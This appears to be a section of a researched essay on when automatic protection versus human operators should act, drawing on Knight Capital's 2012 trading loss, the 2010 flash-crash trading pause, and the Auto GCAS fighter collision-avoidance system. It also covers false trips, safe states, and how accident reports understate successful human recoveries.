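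AI differs from the automation that plants already use more in how hard its failures are to diagnose than in its speed. The relays in Spain didn't use AI, and they still acted too fast for any operator to respond. An engineer can look up a relay's setting to see why it acted, but the agencies warn that an AI model's reasoning may be hard to follow, which makes errors harder to correct and recovery slower. The agent incidents also suggest that diagnosis is difficult, since OpenAI's staff traced the activity to the right test two weeks before the attack and still misjudged it.

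The agencies also ask plants to log their AI systems' actions under an identity separate from that of any other machine or user. Without such a record, accident investigators might not be able to tell whether the AI or a person gave the first wrong command, or when the time available to regain control began.

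## Ways to gain time or to act without people

Designers who find that people would respond too late can gain time by limiting how fast or how far the machine can act. A prompt alarm lets people use more of that time, and practice and a simple prepared response reduce how much they need. If that still isn't enough, automatic protection has to act before people do. The American trading firm Knight Capital had none of these safeguards where it needed them on 1 August 2012, when its software placed faulty orders for 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million.

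### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's order router, SMARS, split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, and a change in 2005 disconnected the counter it used to detect when a customer's order was complete. On 1 August, orders with the reused setting started Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept buying and selling without a limit. It turned 212 customer orders into more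 than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., well before any of those trades, when an internal system began sending staff emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them, but Knight hadn't designed them as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. If the first one had set off an alarm, engineers would have had 89 minutes to find the missed server before the market opened at 9:30.

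An automatic limit on the router's trading would have worked even without that warning. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares collected, but exceeding it didn't stop the orders. Staff had to monitor the account on a screen that didn't show the limit and that lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. At a steady rate, that is about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the router in under a second. The account also held positions from other sources, and a limit that low might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds.

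### Stopping before diagnosing

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

Disconnecting the router would have needed no diagnosis. If the loss grew steadily, at about $10 million a minute, disconnecting after five minutes would have kept it to about $50 million. A prepared action like this also works for unforeseen faults, which the practised responses Bainbridge described don't cover. It would occasionally interrupt service needlessly. SMARS handled at least 1% of US share trading, so customers would have noticed an interruption, but each minute of it would probably have cost far less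 than $10 million.

Practice also makes people faster, but in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers were only about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Saving a second matters when a car is about to leave its lane. At Knight the delay was in deciding what to do, and staff needed clear guidance that they could disconnect the router before they had found the cause of the fault.

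### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Much of the early selling was in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, reports that the E-Mini's price fell about 5% in under five minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day, according to a passage of the official report reproduced in *The Flash Crash*.

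At that moment the exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and share trading, write in their official report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, and that prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33 (extract in Mother Jones, 2010).

During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The pause was meant to interrupt a chain of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one, much as each power plant that disconnected in Spain raised the voltage for the others.

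The five-second pause was shorter than the time airline pilots take to respond to a clear alert. A trader who had been watching prices fall might have had an order ready, but most of the new buying probably came from trading programs. If so, the pause mainly gave those programs time to respond, and people benefited without having to act.

The pause's contribution to the recovery is less certain. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause ultimately led to the rally that restored balance to the share market. The company has an interest in saying so, and a single event can't show whether prices would have turned anyway. FIA, a futures industry association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but that far fewer orders than before were waiting in the market. The largest seller's program also kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's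 *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The timing still supports the exchange's account, because the price reached its lowest point of the day just as the pause began.

FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event. That seems right, because traders would then have to read the news and decide what it meant for prices, which takes much longer than five seconds.

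### A fighter aircraft that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. The pilot may have lost consciousness in a hard turn as blood drained from the brain, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated on a target for too long. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

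A simplified calculation shows why a warning often can't do the same job. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second, with its wings already level. It is losing 100 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull-up curves the path with a radius of about 1,020 metres, so levelling out takes

1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 140 metres.

The pull-up can therefore start as late as 1.4 seconds before impact. Pilots take at least eight seconds to respond to an urgent alert if they have to work out what to do, and the aircraft would lose 800 metres in that time. The warning would have to sound more than nine seconds before impact, when a pilot on a normal attack run may fully intend to pull up. Pilots would hear many false alarms and might learn to ignore them, and an unconscious pilot wouldn't respond at all.

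Engineers used flight tests to find the right moment for an automatic pull-up. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of what felt comfortable. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. From these tests the engineers worked out a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots would stop regarding an automatic pull-up as a nuisance and the last moment when it could still work. For example, if those moments were 2.5 and 1.4 seconds before impact, the budget would be 1.1 seconds. That is long enough for a computer to act but too short for a pilot to respond to a warning.

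Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because its count is older. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, one survivor, a trainee from an allied country, had passed out in flight. Such cases are convincing because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. The true number of pilots saved could be a little lower, since one who was only distracted might have looked up in time. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but Lyons and colleagues present that figure as a design goal based on past accidents.

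### What needless pull-ups cost

The only figure for false activations in service is unofficial. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, recalled three needless pull-ups in 1,000 hours of flying by his unit, or about one every 333 hours.

A version for light aircraft produced far more false activations in tests. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system prevented a collision in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when the researchers fed it position data from more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours, it would have taken control unnecessarily on more than 30% of them, especially near airports. That is at least one false activation for roughly every 75 minutes of flying, more than 250 times the rate the fighter pilot remembered.

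The comparison is rough, because one figure comes from memory and the other from replayed data, in which errors in recorded height caused some of the activations. But light aircraft spend much of their time taking off and landing, and an aircraft that is landing descends towards the ground much like one that is about to crash. The examples from the replayed flights include practice landings and training for emergency landings. A needless pull-up during a real emergency landing could cause the accident the system was meant to prevent.

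False activations also reduce protection indirectly, because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off. A rough measure of the protection they actually get is

Protection in use = share of flying with the system on × share of collisions it prevents when on.

A system that prevents 98.5% of collisions while it is on would prevent only about 59% overall if needless pull-ups led pilots to switch it off for 40% of their flying. A less sensitive version that prevented 90% but stayed on 95% of the time would prevent about 86%. This helps explain why the designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed named the absence of false alarms as the main reason they trusted the system.

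Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system to save them may fly more aggressively. The system would then have more collisions to prevent, so its count of saves would look better as pilots took more risks.

### Where stopping is safe

What a system's protection can do depends largely on whether the system has a safe state. Knight's router could have stopped at any moment, but Auto GCAS has to keep the aircraft flying.

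| System | If it stops | What somebody still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Petrol pipeline | The delivery waits | Nothing urgent |
| Train | It stands on the track | Keep other trains away |
| Trading firm's router | Customers' orders wait | Deal with the shares already bought or sold |
| Aircraft in flight | It can't stop in the air | Keep flying until it lands |
| Power grid | Millions of people lose power | Restart it, which took up to 16 hours in parts of Spain |
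| Ventilator | The patient may stop breathing | Ventilate by hand, sometimes within a minute |

Automatic train braking is useful because a stopped train is usually safe, although the stationary train at Fort Totten was safe only as long as the control system detected it. If a stop button shuts off the automated system supporting an aircraft, a power grid or a patient, something else has to take over the essential work, such as a second flight computer or a bag squeezed by hand.

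A system can also lose its safe state as it operates. An aircraft can stop on the runway early in its take-off, but after a certain speed too little runway remains, and the crew has to take off even with a fault. Stopping was the right response ten seconds earlier but is now dangerous, so crews need to know in advance when that change happens.

### Emergency stop or temporary intervention?

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that operators let a doubtful process continue because pressing the emergency button may mean a costly interruption and a slow restart. He proposes temporary interventions instead. The automation stays active in the background while a person pauses it, steers it or changes one of its settings, and then it resumes.

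Herrmann's example is the automatic brake in trucks. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the brake may come on needlessly, so some drivers switch it off beforehand and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the brake for a set time would prevent them from leaving it off. A minor, reversible intervention like this shortens the decision time in the timing formula, because the operator risks little by acting before the diagnosis is certain. Herrmann based his proposal on theory and examples and did not measure how much sooner people would act.

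The five-second trading pause suited a market that was briefly short of buyers. It would have been useless at Knight, because the faulty server would have started sending orders again as soon as the pause ended. The 737 MAX pilots had the same problem with their trim switches, which held MCAS off for only five seconds at a time. A temporary intervention works if the problem is likely to pass or if the operator uses the time to fix it. Otherwise, the automation should stay off until someone confirms the fault is gone, even if restarting is expensive.

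### When the protection causes the failure

Automatic protection can start a failure or spread one. Spain's relays protected individual power plants but brought down the grid, and something similar happened in the stock market on 6 May 2010. According to SIFMA, after futures prices fell, the automated systems of firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares also paused. Each firm had good reason to stop trading in a market it didn't understand, but their withdrawal left too few buyers.

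Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that differences in rules between exchanges aggravated the fall. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving fast, while other exchanges carried on. A slowdown gives buyers time to arrive only if sellers can't trade elsewhere.

Halts may also make a market harder to trade in. On 24 August 2015, another turbulent day, the gap between buying and selling prices for exchange-traded funds was seven times its average over the next five trading days, according to an SEC analysis. The gap was wider for funds with more trading pauses. The pauses may have widened it, but the most volatile funds would have had both wide gaps and many pauses anyway.

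The usual reply is that protection is less likely to act wrongly if designers require independent sensors to agree. Suppose the sensors fail independently, and each one misses 1 in 100 real dangers and reports a danger in 1 in 100 safe situations.

| Protection acts when | Real dangers missed | False trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only sensor reports danger | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors does | 0.01% | 2% |
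| Both of two sensors do | 2% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates false trips but doubles the number of missed dangers. That is sensible for software that can push an airliner's nose down, such as the redesigned MCAS, but it was a bad choice for the backup probes at Taum Sauk, where stopping the pumps needlessly would have done little harm. If the system has a safe state, either sensor alone should usually be enough to trigger it. A third sensor improves both figures but adds equipment to maintain. None of this helps if the sensors share a fault, as Taum Sauk's level sensors did.

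Limiting the protection's authority makes false trips less harmful but not less frequent. Auto GCAS, for example, performs one familiar manoeuvre, which the pilot can override, and then hands back control. The limit can also leave the protection too weak for an unusually severe danger, so designers have to decide whether that is worse than a more harmful false trip.

Testing can reveal false trips before they do harm. Replaying recorded flights showed, without putting a pilot at risk, that the light-aircraft system needed more work. Spain's proposed automated shunt reactors could be tested similarly on past voltage records. Knight never retested Power Peg after changing it in 2005. The SEC thought a retest could have revealed the broken counter, and that having a second technician check the installation in 2012 could have prevented the losses.

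### The recoveries that accident reports leave out

Accident reports make people look less capable than they are, because a successful recovery rarely leads to an investigation. The earlier Lion Air crew's recovery is well known only because the same aircraft crashed the next day, and an engineer learned of the Washington Metro's near-collisions of 2005 only by chance. When a distracted fighter pilot looks up and recovers, nobody records a save, although Auto GCAS would have been credited with one if it had pulled up a moment earlier.

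Judging crews only by accident reports can be misleading. In an invented example, crews face 10,000 serious malfunctions and correct all but 50, which end in accidents. Investigators who read only the 50 accident reports would see people failing every time. They might recommend an automatic system that would have prevented 40 of those accidents. But if that system replaced the crews and mishandled just 1% of the 9,950 malfunctions they used to correct, it would cause about 100 new accidents. The total would rise from 50 to about 110.

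Observers on ordinary flights can count how often crews deal with a malfunction. This count measures safety work that accident reports leave out. It doesn't measure how many accidents the crews prevented, since some malfunctions are harmless and the automation would have handled others. To estimate the number of accidents prevented, researchers would have to work out what would have happened without the crew, for instance by replaying the malfunctions in a simulator with nobody at the controls. They would also need to subtract the problems that crews caused themselves.

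The evidence on automation has the same bias. Nobody investigates the many times an autopilot corrects for a gust or a relay disconnects a faulty line, so reports on the 737 MAX and the Spanish blackout are weak evidence of how often automatic systems work as intended. A fair comparison needs the successes and failures of both people and machines in the same kind of situation.

Without such figures, speed is a reasonable basis for dividing the work between people and machines. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, would leave tasks such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds to machines, and would require human approval for decisions such as how to restore service after a failure. They argue that people are better at interpreting situations nobody planned for, though they acknowledge that stress and too much information impair human judgment. They offer no measurements,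 but restoring service usually leaves time for a person to check the decision.

Auto GCAS shows how a machine can protect people without taking over recoveries they would have made themselves. It waits until the pilot has almost no time left, so most pilots who were going to pull up have already done so. In the invented example, protection that acted only after the crews had failed could prevent 40 accidents without taking over the 9,950 malfunctions they would have corrected, though false trips would still cause some harm. A machine can wait like this only if it can still succeed after the person's time has run out. On JetBlue 1230, for example, a system that waited for the crew to act would have been too late to protect the unbelted passengers.
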